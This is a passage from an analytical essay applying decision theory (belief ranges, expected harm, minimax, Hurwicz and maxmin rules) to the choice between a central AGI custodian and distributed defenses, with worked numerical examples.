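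Suppose a panel assesses the custodian and returns [0.05, 0.35, 0.60], where the numbers represent evidence that compromise will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is then 0.05 and Plausibility is 0.65. This range is a fair description of an unestimable probability and more honest than a point estimate, but it doesn't settle which arrangement to choose, because the break-even value of 0.17 falls inside it. Lohn's conversion gives 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, which favors central control. Another common conversion splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes and gives 0.05 + 0.30, or 0.35, which favors distributed defense. The same evidence can therefore favor either arrangement, depending on how the conversion treats ignorance.

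Combining experts' views raises a similar problem. Lohn takes one expert who is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and 85 percent certain that none will occur, and another whose figures are 20 and 80. Two standard methods of merging their views handle the conflict differently. Dempster's rule spreads it proportionally over what the experts agree on and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.042. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance and gives 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce varied and even paradoxical results, and that experts asked for Belief and Plausibility are still attempting to "quantify the unknowable." They may do this less accurately than they estimate probabilities, which analysts have had more practice with. Lohn's main claim is about communication, and there the case is strong. An official who asks separately for the evidence that a custodian will fail and the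 evidence that it won't is more likely to notice when there is very little of either.

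## How the expected-harm comparison breaks down, and the case for keeping it

When nobody can defend a single value of *p*, the chance that the custodian is compromised, an analyst can still compare the arrangements over a range of values. Sometimes the same arrangement has the lower expected harm throughout. The comparison fails when the better arrangement changes within the range, or when expected harm depends mostly on outcomes too rare for anyone to have observed. Some decision theorists make a serious case that people should choose by their best guess even then.

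### When the answer changes within the range

Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence allows any *p* between 0.001 and 0.25, and any *q*, the chance that dispersed defenses fail, between 0.05 and 0.30. The range for *p* matches the gap between skeptical and worried forecasters in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), though they were forecasting an AI catastrophe, not the compromise of a custodian.

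Central control has an expected harm of 10 + 90*p*, and distributed defense has 20 + 50*q*. They compare as follows at the extremes of the two ranges.

| *p* | *q* | Central control | Distributed defense | Lower expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 10.1 | 22.5 | Central control |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 10.1 | 35 | Central control |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 32.5 | 22.5 | Distributed defense |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 32.5 | 35 | Central control |

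The break-even probability, (1 + 5*q*)/9, runs from 0.14 to 0.28. At the low end of *p*, central control has lower expected harm than distributed defense whatever *q* is. At the high end, it does so only if *q* is above 0.25. The mixed design never has the lowest expected harm in this range, however strongly the two failures are correlated.

Central control has the lower expected harm for about 82 percent of the possible pairs of *p* and *q*. This is not the probability that central control is the better choice, because the evidence gives no reason to treat every pair as equally likely. Expected harm rises linearly with *p*, so an analyst's beliefs about *p* affect the comparison only through their average. An analyst who spreads belief evenly over the range for *p* gets an average of about 0.13, which favors central control at every *q* in its range. Another who gives 60 percent weight to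 0.25 and 40 percent to 0.001 gets an average of 0.15, which favors distributed defense if *q* is 0.05.

A range for *p* of 0.001 to 0.13 would still settle the choice, because all of it lies below 0.14. Better evidence about *q* could also settle it. If dispersed defenses have at least a one-in-four chance of failing, central control is the better choice for every *p* up to 0.25. It may be easier to study *q* than *p*, because anyone can time how quickly hospitals install a software patch, while a custodian has to keep its weaknesses secret.

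### When rare outcomes dominate the sum

Losses in the running example stop at 100. Without a ceiling, expected harm can depend almost entirely on the tail, meaning the rare, extreme outcomes in a probability distribution. Suppose that harms around 1,000 are a tenth as likely as harms around 100, harms around 10,000 are a tenth as likely as harms around 1,000, and so on. Each level then adds the same amount to expected harm, and the total grows without limit as worse outcomes are included. A distribution is *fat-tailed* when its extreme outcomes become less likely this slowly.

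In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance can produce a fat tail even where the underlying process has a thin one. If a future shock to the economy follows a bell curve whose center and spread the analyst knows, the chance of a shock more than five standard deviations worse than the center is about 1 in 3.5 million.

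Now suppose the analyst has to estimate the spread from nine past shocks. The true spread could be larger than the estimate, so the analyst averages over all the spreads that the data allow. This gives the *predictive distribution*, the analyst's overall probabilities for the next shock. With a standard neutral assumption about the spread, a shock more than five estimated standard deviations on the bad side now has a chance of about 1 in 2,700, over a thousand times higher. More data makes the tail thinner, but after *n* observations the density at a large distance *x* from the center still falls roughly as 1/*x*ⁿ⁺¹, far more slowly than a bell curve.

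The last step is to account for how much a shock hurts. In Weitzman's model, a shock of size *x* divides consumption by *e*ˣ. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less, and under the utility function economists commonly use, the shock multiplies that value by *e* to the power *ηx*, where *η* measures risk aversion. The analyst finds the expected value by multiplying this exponential by the shock's probability and summing over ever larger shocks. The probability shrinks only as a power of *x*, and the exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite.

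Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Strictly, the infinite quantity is the amount of consumption society should give up today to guarantee one more unit in the future. Nordhaus (2010) restates the result as an indefinitely large expected loss, under which economists cannot apply cost-benefit analysis. If every policy leaves the expected loss infinite, the calculation can't rank them.

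Even a long record of smaller harms is little help in estimating the chance of an extreme one. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deaths per attack follow a clear power law. Extending that power law to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation needs seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve, too small to notice in the data, could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. Analysts assessing a custodian have no comparable record to extrapolate from.

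### What a ceiling on harm leaves open

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about which distributions analysts choose, but argues that the theorem does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. The theorem requires that the tail be fat enough and that the value of an extra unit of consumption rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society should pay almost any price to remove a tiny chance of ruin, yet people accept small risks of death to save a few minutes on a journey. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and the usual comparison can still be made.

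I find no good reason to treat the harm from a captured custodian as literally infinite, and Nordhaus's objection seems right on that point.

Weitzman (2011) was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to his particular formalism. Putting a ceiling on harm makes expected harm finite, but a milder version of the problem remains because the result can depend heavily on where the analyst sets the ceiling.

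Suppose compromise of the custodian causes a loss of at least 100, and the chance that the loss exceeds any higher level *h* is 100/*h*, up to a ceiling of *K*. The average loss from compromise is then 100(1 + ln(*K*/100)), where ln is the natural logarithm. At *q* = 0.1, the break-even probability depends on the ceiling as follows.

| Ceiling on harm | Average loss if the custodian is compromised | Break-even probability |
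|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.167 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | 561 | 0.027 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,021 | 0.015 |

An adviser who puts *p* at 0.03 would choose central control if the ceiling is 1,000 and distributed defense if it is 10,000. The adviser cannot determine from observation which ceiling is right.

This calculation is also one-sided, because it lets the harm from the custodian's failure grow without limit but caps the harm from dispersed capabilities, and that assumption determines the result. Dispersed capabilities could lead to an engineered pandemic as bad as anything a captured custodian might do. If both failures can cause the same very large loss, the smaller numbers in the table become negligible and the break-even value of *p* approaches *q*, so the better arrangement is the one less likely to fail. If both losses are infinite, expected harm gives no ranking.

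In a related trap called *Pascal's mugging*, a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides every other consideration. To guard against this, *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* proposes that before relying on an expected loss, an analyst should have a credible lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of rival hypotheses whose expected losses could be as large. The survey matters most for the choice between central control and distributed defense, because an analyst considering the unlikely but extreme losses under one arrangement would also have to include those under the other.

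### The argument that a rational chooser needs a number

A government still has to choose. Many decision theorists think it should still form its best estimate of *p* and minimize expected harm, and two classic arguments support this view.

In *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey treated bets as a way to measure belief. The argument that grew out of his essay has three premises. First, a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays out if the event happens. Second, if those prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can arrange trades that lose the person money whatever happens. Third, a rational person doesn't accept a certain loss. So rational degrees of belief obey the rules of probability.

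For example, an official might pay 20 for a ticket that pays 100 if the custodian is compromised, and 90 for a ticket that pays 100 if it isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the official spends 110 to receive 100 and loses 10 either way.

The premise about prices is the easiest to reject. A cautious official might buy the first ticket only at 5 or less, sell it only at 65 or more, and refuse to trade in between. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit against these prices. The official's beliefs are consistent but fit a range of probabilities, much like the range between Belief and Plausibility, and the argument gives no reason to narrow that range to a single probability.

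Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), began with choices and derived both probabilities and values from them. His main conditions are these:

1. A person can rank any two options, and the rankings are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
2. If two options have the same result in some state, that state makes no difference to the choice between them. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*.
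3. How good an outcome is does not depend on the state in which it occurs.
4. Which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.

Savage proved that anyone who meets certain conditions, some of them technical, chooses as if they assigned a single probability to every event and a numerical value to every outcome, then picked the option with the highest expected value. An official who meets the conditions therefore has a value of *p*, even if they have never stated it.

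The sure-thing principle looks reasonable in the running example. When the custodian is sound and the defenses hold, distributed defense and the mixed design both lose 20, so that state seems irrelevant to anyone choosing between them. The ranking condition is more doubtful. An official with almost no evidence might be unable to say whether central control is better than, worse than or as good as distributed defense. Savage's theorem does not apply to such an official, even though this is the person who needs advice.

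A more practical argument is that every choice implies a probability. A government that builds a custodian when *q* is 0.1 is acting as if *p* were below 0.17, and it might as well say so and let critics examine the figure. This is good advice for a government that chooses by expected harm. But a government could choose central control by some other rule, and then its choice would not show what it believes about *p*. Even when a government does choose by expected harm, its choice shows only whether its estimate of *p* is above or below 0.17.

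Coherence also does not guarantee accuracy. An adviser who puts *p* at 0.001 and one who puts it at 0.25 can both satisfy all of Savage's conditions and still recommend opposite policies.

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) tested Savage's conditions with two imaginary urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer the known urn when betting on red and also when betting on black. No single probability explains both preferences. The first implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn and the second implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

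A second setup tests the sure-thing principle directly. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B because they know that A has a one-in-three chance of winning, and D to C because they know that D has a two-in-three chance. But A and B pay the same on yellow, and so do C and D. If yellow is irrelevant, both choices are between betting on red and betting on black, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C.

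Defenders of Savage call this pattern a mistake that people should correct once they see it. Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices after reconsidering them in light of the conditions. The economist Howard Raiffa answered that a coin toss removes the advantage of the known urn. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from the unknown urn has exactly a one-in-two chance of winning, whatever the mixture, so paying extra for the known urn wastes money.

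Raiffa's reply works for urns, where a player can choose the color. A government cannot cancel its ignorance about a custodian by tossing a coin between central control and distributed defense, because that would only average the two expected harms, both of which depend on unknown probabilities.

A dislike of unknown odds doesn't necessarily favor distributed defense, because its odds are also unknown. Over the illustrative ranges, expected harm runs from 22.5 to 35 under distributed defense and from about 10 to 32.5 under central control. Ellsberg's examples make it reasonable to treat poorly supported probabilities differently from well-supported ones, but a decision-maker still needs a rule for doing so, such as judging each option by its worst expected harm over the range.

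### Whether forecasts should guide policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only by induction, deduction, or subjective judgment. Induction needs a set of similar past events, and they find none for human extinction by AI. Deduction needs a reliable theory, such as the physics that lets astronomers extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. That leaves subjective judgment, which they describe as guesswork unless the forecaster has a track record that applies to the question.

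They also argue that track records cannot expose someone who exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it and the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for one-in-a-million events. To be 95 percent sure that the honest forecaster would score better, an evaluator would need on the order of 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. These numbers are so large because the forecasters differ on only 1 percent of events, and their scores on those events are nearly the same. The logarithmic rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a higher probability.

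Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these particular numbers to restrict what people do, because a state should be able to justify such restrictions to the people they burden. They do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. They prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting on the essay asks why the same policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. The question is fair, because forecasts too unreliable to support restriction are also too unreliable to show that restriction is unnecessary.

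An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible" is a claim about its probability, and readers attach very different percentages to such words. People can also use numbers to track how opinion changes. Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance in mid-December 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023, then 45 percent on January 28 and 70 percent by February 11. News articles from those weeks conflicted about whether Russia would invade, which it did on February 24.

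The Ukraine forecast is evidence that people can usefully forecast a war without a clean set of precedents. It is weaker evidence about AI catastrophe, because forecasters could watch troops gather at a border and the question was settled within months. The reply is most persuasive on communication, and it leaves the objection about track records for very small risks largely unanswered.

Discussion alone has not made estimates of AI risk converge. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people, 11 skeptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks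 the participants read, argued online and by video call, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The skeptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts credited growing attention from policymakers and the public. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would detect dangerous abilities, such as self-replication, in AI systems. Learning the answer is expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

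The range from 0.001 to 0.25 is not a confidence interval, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed. In a larger tournament the year before, the median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, an eightfold gap rather than a 250-fold one. The skeptics and the concerned group in Rosenberg's study were also closer on a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, to which they gave a 30 percent and a 40 percent chance respectively. Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the two groups failed to converge, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Lohn notes that Rosenberg and colleagues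 have since called for giving more weight to alternatives to probability.

The wording of a question can change the answer enormously. titotal describes a survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. Researchers then gave respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median became 1 in 15 million. The respondents were not specialists, so the result doesn't carry over directly to forecasters, but it is a reason to distrust any estimate of *p* that comes from asking a question in only one way.

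### What each side could say about a custodian

Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reject any precise *p* for a custodian of AGI. They oppose restricting AI development, and they think high risk estimates deserve special scrutiny because advocates use them to justify restrictions. In a footnote, they say that if people ever used low estimates to argue for restrictive policies, possible underestimation would deserve the same scrutiny. A proposal for a custodian meets that description because it restricts everyone outside the center and rests partly on a low estimate of the chance of compromise. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, its backers should have to justify both a high estimate of the danger from dispersal and a low estimate of the danger from the center.

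Their statistical objection is weaker here than for extinction, because the dispute over a custodian concerns values of *p* around 0.1 to 0.3, where bad calibration is much easier to detect. The number of forecasts needed to expose an exaggerator grows with the inverse of the exaggerator's lowest forecast, raised to the fourth power under the logarithmic rule and the sixth under the Brier score. If the lowest forecast is 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the number drops to roughly ten thousand under the logarithmic rule and a million under the Brier score. An evaluator would still have to assume that skill at forecasting elections or wars carries over to forecasting espionage and coups.

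A forecaster could reply by breaking *p* into questions that have answers within a few years, such as whether a leading laboratory will disclose a theft of model weights by 2028, or whether, if the government merges several laboratories, an outside audit will find a serious breach within two years. These questions are more useful than a single probability of doom, and they can specify which arrangement is in place. The question about theft, however, would miss any that laboratories did not disclose.

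Breaking the problem into parts can also mislead an analyst who wrongly treats the parts as independent. titotal's example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50 percent chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 0.016. The stages were probably not independent, since a candidate strong enough to survive one is more likely to survive the next. An analyst could make the same mistake with a theft that requires six steps. If each step has a 50 percent chance and the steps are independent, the thief succeeds 1.6 percent of the time. If a thief skilled enough for one step is skilled enough for all six, the chance is 50 percent. Every break-even value in the illustrative range lies between these two answers.

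### Judging which side of the line *p* is on

People can use break-even analysis without agreeing on *p*. American regulators already use it when they cannot quantify a benefit. Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis issued in 2003, suggested asking how small the unquantified benefits could be before a rule stopped being worth its cost. To apply the method to the custodian, the analyst fixes the losses and a range for *q*, calculates the break-even line, and asks advisers whether *p* is above or below it.

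In the running example, *p* below 0.14 favors central control for every *q* between 0.05 and 0.30, and *p* above 0.28 favors distributed defense. Advisers who put *p* at 0.005, 0.02 and 0.13 can therefore all recommend central control, even though the highest estimate is 26 times the lowest. One skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues argued similarly that a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high".

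Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this kind of analysis more easily than a forecast. An official can defend the claim that compromise is less likely than one in seven by explaining who guards the weights, which rivals want to steal them and which courts oversee the custodian. Critics can then dispute each part of the explanation. A forecaster with a precise estimate loses nothing under this approach, because the estimate also shows whether the probability is above or below one in seven.

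The analyst can also run the calculation in reverse to test other assumptions. Suppose an adviser is confident that *p* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.1. Distributed defense would then have the lower expected harm only if compromise caused a loss above 310, more than three times the figure in the table. People who disagree about the custodian can argue about whether compromise could cause a loss that large, which may be more productive than arguing about the exact value of *p*.

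Advisers who put *p* between 0.14 and 0.28 still need better evidence about *q* before they can answer. Those who can say only that *p* is between 0.001 and 0.25 can't tell which side of the line it falls on, so expected harm doesn't settle the choice for them.

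## Minimax: choosing by the worst case

An official who can say only that *p* lies between 0.001 and 0.25 might treat every state as equally likely, an approach philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. Each of the four states in the running example would then have a probability of one quarter. Expected harm would be 55 for central control, 45 for distributed defense and 48.75 for the mixed design.

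But the answer depends on how the official counts states. Suppose the official lists three ways for distributed defenses to fail (an epidemic, a cyberattack and a breakdown in monitoring) and only one way for them to hold. The chance of failure becomes three quarters, the expected harm of distributed defense rises to 57.5, and central control becomes the better choice. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal.

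Minimax uses no probabilities at all. It compares the options only by the worst loss each could bring.

### Wald's rule

The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions around this kind of comparison in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). As Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, explains, a decision-maker needs a list of options *C*, a list of possible states *S*, and a number for how each option turns out in each state. If *L*(*c*, *s*) is the loss from option *c* in state *s*, minimax solves

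min over *c* in *C* of [max over *s* in *S* of *L*(*c*, *s*)]

The part in brackets finds each option's largest loss, and the outer step picks the option where that loss is smallest. If the numbers measure welfare instead, the same rule picks the option with the highest minimum welfare and is called maximin.

| | Central control | Distributed defense | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss | 10 | 20 | 20 |
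| Largest loss | 100 | 70 | 75 |
| Where the largest loss occurs | States 2 and 4 | States 3 and 4 | State 4 |

Minimax picks distributed defense, with the mixed design a close second. Neither *p* nor *q* affects the result.

Wald was mainly concerned with choices that depend on data, such as accepting a shipment if a sample passes inspection. A similar plan here would audit a proposed custodian, build it if it passes, and rely on distributed defense if it fails. Suppose the audit passes every custodian that would stay sound and catches 99 percent of those that would later be compromised. Wald's method averages each plan's loss over the possible audit results in each state, then compares plans by their worst average.

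The audit plan does worst when the custodian would be compromised and the defenses fail. It then loses 100 one time in a hundred and 70 the rest of the time, an average of 70.3. Distributed defense without an audit never loses more than 70, so it is the minimax choice by a margin of 0.3. Yet if the custodian were sound and the defenses failed, the audit plan would lose only 10, while distributed defense without an audit would lose 70.

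### Opponents who choose the state

Minimax is much easier to defend when an enemy decides which state occurs. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose an enemy can see which arrangement a government has built, can bring about any of the four states, and wants to do as much harm as possible. The enemy would compromise the custodian under central control, causing a loss of 100, and break the defenses under distributed defense, causing a loss of 70. The government should then expect the worst case under either arrangement, so minimizing the worst-case loss also minimizes the expected loss.

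Choosing at random doesn't help here, although in many games of this kind it helps a player by keeping the opponent from preparing. The double failure in state 4 brings the largest loss under every arrangement, so the enemy would choose it whatever the government did. Any random choice between central control and distributed defense would then have an expected loss above 70.

Real attackers adapt to the defenses they face, but few want to do as much harm as possible. An intelligence service that steals the custodian's weights probably wants to use them without starting a war, and a faction that captures the custodian wants a functioning country to rule. If these aims kept the loss from compromise below 70, central control would be the minimax choice.

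Some groups do want mass death. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But a cult is much less likely than a major government to break into a well-guarded custodian, and more likely to misuse a model that anyone can download. An enemy who could defeat dispersed defenses but not the custodian would cause a loss of 70 under distributed defense and leave the loss under central control at 10. Against that enemy alone, minimax favors central control. The argument from hostile opponents therefore supports distributed defense only if some enemy is both willing to cause the worst harm and able to compromise the custodian.

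### When precaution is reasonable

Officials sometimes leave a risk out of their analysis because they cannot estimate it. *Uncertainty* (Farber, 2011) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. Considering worst cases prevents this mistake, but even the best-known defenders of maximin recommend it only in special circumstances.

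The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for principles of a just society. He described it as a rule of thumb that suits situations with three features, which Sunstein sets out as follows:

1. The chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

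In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these into a core precautionary principle, under which people should act to avoid the worst case when all three conditions hold. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should choose B, because the extra $50 isn't worth the possibility of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, and he thought climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified. Sunstein remarks that the crops example now looks badly out of date, which is a reason to be cautious about declaring that any new technology meets the conditions.

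The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition for central AI control to meet. But Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, in which a probability could be almost anything, from bounded uncertainty, in which it lies within a known range. An official who can defend a range of 0.001 to 0.25 for *p* faces bounded uncertainty. Minimax does not use that range, so it gives the same answer as it would if *p* could be 1.

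The condition about small gains fails in the running example. Distributed defense guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 70, and central control would improve on that by 60 points if the custodian stayed sound and the defenses failed. Rawls had in mind a guaranteed minimum that people would find satisfactory, and a loss of 70 out of 100 isn't satisfactory. If the defenses were strong enough that their failure meant a loss of only 30, central control could save at most 20 points, and risking a loss of 100 for that would look much more like risking a bullet for $50.

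Sunstein doubts that real policy disputes often meet this condition. He argues that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. When the condition does hold, the principle is close to trivial, since almost anyone would pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe.

A captured custodian that supports a permanent dictatorship is surely an unacceptable outcome, but an engineered pandemic under distributed defense may be unacceptable too. Rawls's argument favors distributed defense only if a loss of 70 is tolerable and a loss of 100 is not.

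Gardiner's requirement of realism seems easier to meet, because coups, spies and secret abuses of power have all happened. But as Sunstein notes, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves judging its probability, so the requirement brings back some of the estimation that the rule was meant to avoid. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the whole approach. It disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases, and instead proposes a set of separate precautionary practices drawn from navigation.

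Sunstein has become more cautious about maximin over time. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he found the rule appealing whenever probabilities are missing. In his 2020 article *Maximin*, he concluded that it is generally a bad rule for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being, but that it can be attractive under four conditions. In two of these, the worst outcome is so likely or so bad that expected harm could justify eliminating it even without maximin. The other two are missing probabilities and fat tails.

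By 2024 Sunstein was recommending a rough comparison between how much worse the worst case is and how much people give up to avoid it. In the running example, central control's worst case is 30 points worse than distributed defense's. If the custodian stays sound, choosing distributed defense gives up 10 points when the defenses hold and 60 when they fail. By Sunstein's test, the case for minimax here is weak.

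### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires catching a plane. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a crash, so maximin requires the New Yorker to refuse it, however safe the flight and however good the job. Followed consistently, the rule would also forbid crossing a street or getting married.

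Harsanyi traces the problem to a failure of continuity. A bad outcome should eventually stop controlling the decision as it becomes less likely, but under maximin it never does. In the running example, if everyone knew that *p* was 0.001 and *q* was 0.30, central control would have an expected harm of 10.1 and distributed defense 35. Minimax would still pick distributed defense. Harsanyi argues that maximin is sensible only when it leads to roughly the same choice as expected utility.

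Rawls's defenders can reply that the flight is the wrong kind of example. Airlines have long accident records, so the New Yorker has reliable probabilities and should use them. This answers the example but not Harsanyi's deeper view that a rational person always has some degree of belief to act on.

Other economists made a related complaint, that only someone infinitely risk-averse would choose by maximin. Sunstein thinks the complaint is mistaken under pure uncertainty, because a person who doesn't know the odds isn't giving too much weight to a one-in-a-million chance. He concedes that it can succeed when uncertainty is bounded and the chance of disaster is known to fall within a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 percent. If evidence put the custodian's risk that low, minimax would be very hard to defend.

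Another problem with minimax is that a single far-fetched state can determine the choice. Suppose a critic of distributed defense adds a fifth state in which someone uses a dispersed model to release a pathogen that no defense can stop, causing a loss of 100. Distributed defense would then have the same worst case as central control, and minimax would no longer prefer it. The critic would only have to show that the new state belonged on the list, not that it was likely.

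Manski says a decision-maker should build a credible list of states by combining plausible theory with the available data, rather than including whatever someone can imagine. This is sensible advice, but it leaves a sharp cutoff, because a state just credible enough to include counts in full while a slightly less credible one doesn't count at all.

The rule can also use up a budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to a thousand hazards with catastrophic worst cases and unknown probabilities, along with others that are extremely bad and up to 90 percent likely. If the society followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first catastrophic hazard it tackled and have nothing left for the highly likely harms.

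Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule that can give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring better ones. It starts from an option's worst outcome and adds the improvement that better outcomes would bring. Expected utility multiplies each improvement by the chance of getting it, while a risk-avoidant person might multiply it by the square of that chance. With squared chances, central control would score 100 − 90(1 − *p*)² and distributed defense 70 − 50(1 − *q*)², where lower scores are better. At *q* = 0.1, the break-even value of *p* falls from about 0.17 under expected utility to about 0.115.

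Buchak argues that policymakers who don't know how other people feel about risk should assume those people are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Governments would then demand more of a custodian, but they would not reject every custodian regardless of its chance of compromise. The rule still requires an estimate of *p*. It does distinguish a dislike of bad outcomes from a dislike of unknown odds, two reasons for caution that are easy to confuse. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a dislike of bad outcomes is the better foundation for precaution.

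### Hurwicz's rule

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. If the weight on the worst case is *α*, the scores in the running example are:

- central control: 10(1 − *α*) + 100*α* = 10 + 90*α*
- distributed defense: 20(1 − *α*) + 70*α* = 20 + 50*α*
- mixed design: 20(1 − *α*) + 75*α* = 20 + 55*α*

Central control scores better than distributed defense when 10 + 90*α* is less than 20 + 50*α*, that is, when *α* is below 0.25. The mixed design never has the best score. With *α* = 1 the rule is the same as minimax, and with *α* = 0 it picks the option with the best possible outcome, which is central control.

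Hurwicz's rule is appealing because it counts good outcomes. Sunstein makes a similar point about new technologies that might bring miracles, arguing that if two options have roughly equal downsides, people should take the one with a vastly better upside. But Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes. The mixed design loses 55 if only the custodian fails and 45 if only the defenses fail, and changing either number to 30 would not affect its score.

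It is also hard to choose *α*, because it measures the chooser's pessimism, and no audit or historical record can show that 0.2 is right and 0.3 is wrong. In this example *α* also works exactly like a probability, because every option does best when nothing fails and worst when both failures occur. An official with an *α* of 0.25 ranks the options the same way as someone who believes there is a 25 percent chance of both failures and otherwise none. Someone who used *α* because they refused to estimate *p* would in effect be using an estimate with no evidence behind it.

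### Worst expected harm over a set of probabilities

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler offered a rule for people who can narrow down the probabilities but can't settle on a single set. The chooser lists every probability assignment that the evidence allows, finds each option's worst expected harm across them, and picks the option whose worst expected harm is smallest. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people choose this way if they satisfy a weakened version of the classical conditions for rational choice and never object to hedging between options they like equally.

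The rule explains the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones in an unknown mix. A $100 bet on red has an expected value of $33, while a bet on black could be worth nothing, so the rule favors red. If yellow also wins, the bet on red could still be worth only $33, while the bet on black has an expected value of $67 whatever the mix, so the rule favors black.

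In the running example, suppose again that *p* lies between 0.001 and 0.25 and *q* between 0.05 and 0.30. Each arrangement does worst at the upper ends of these ranges. The table compares the results with those for a narrower and a wider set of probabilities, assuming that the two failures are independent.

| Probabilities allowed | Central control | Distributed defense | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
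| *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.10 | 14.5 | 25 | 24.2 |
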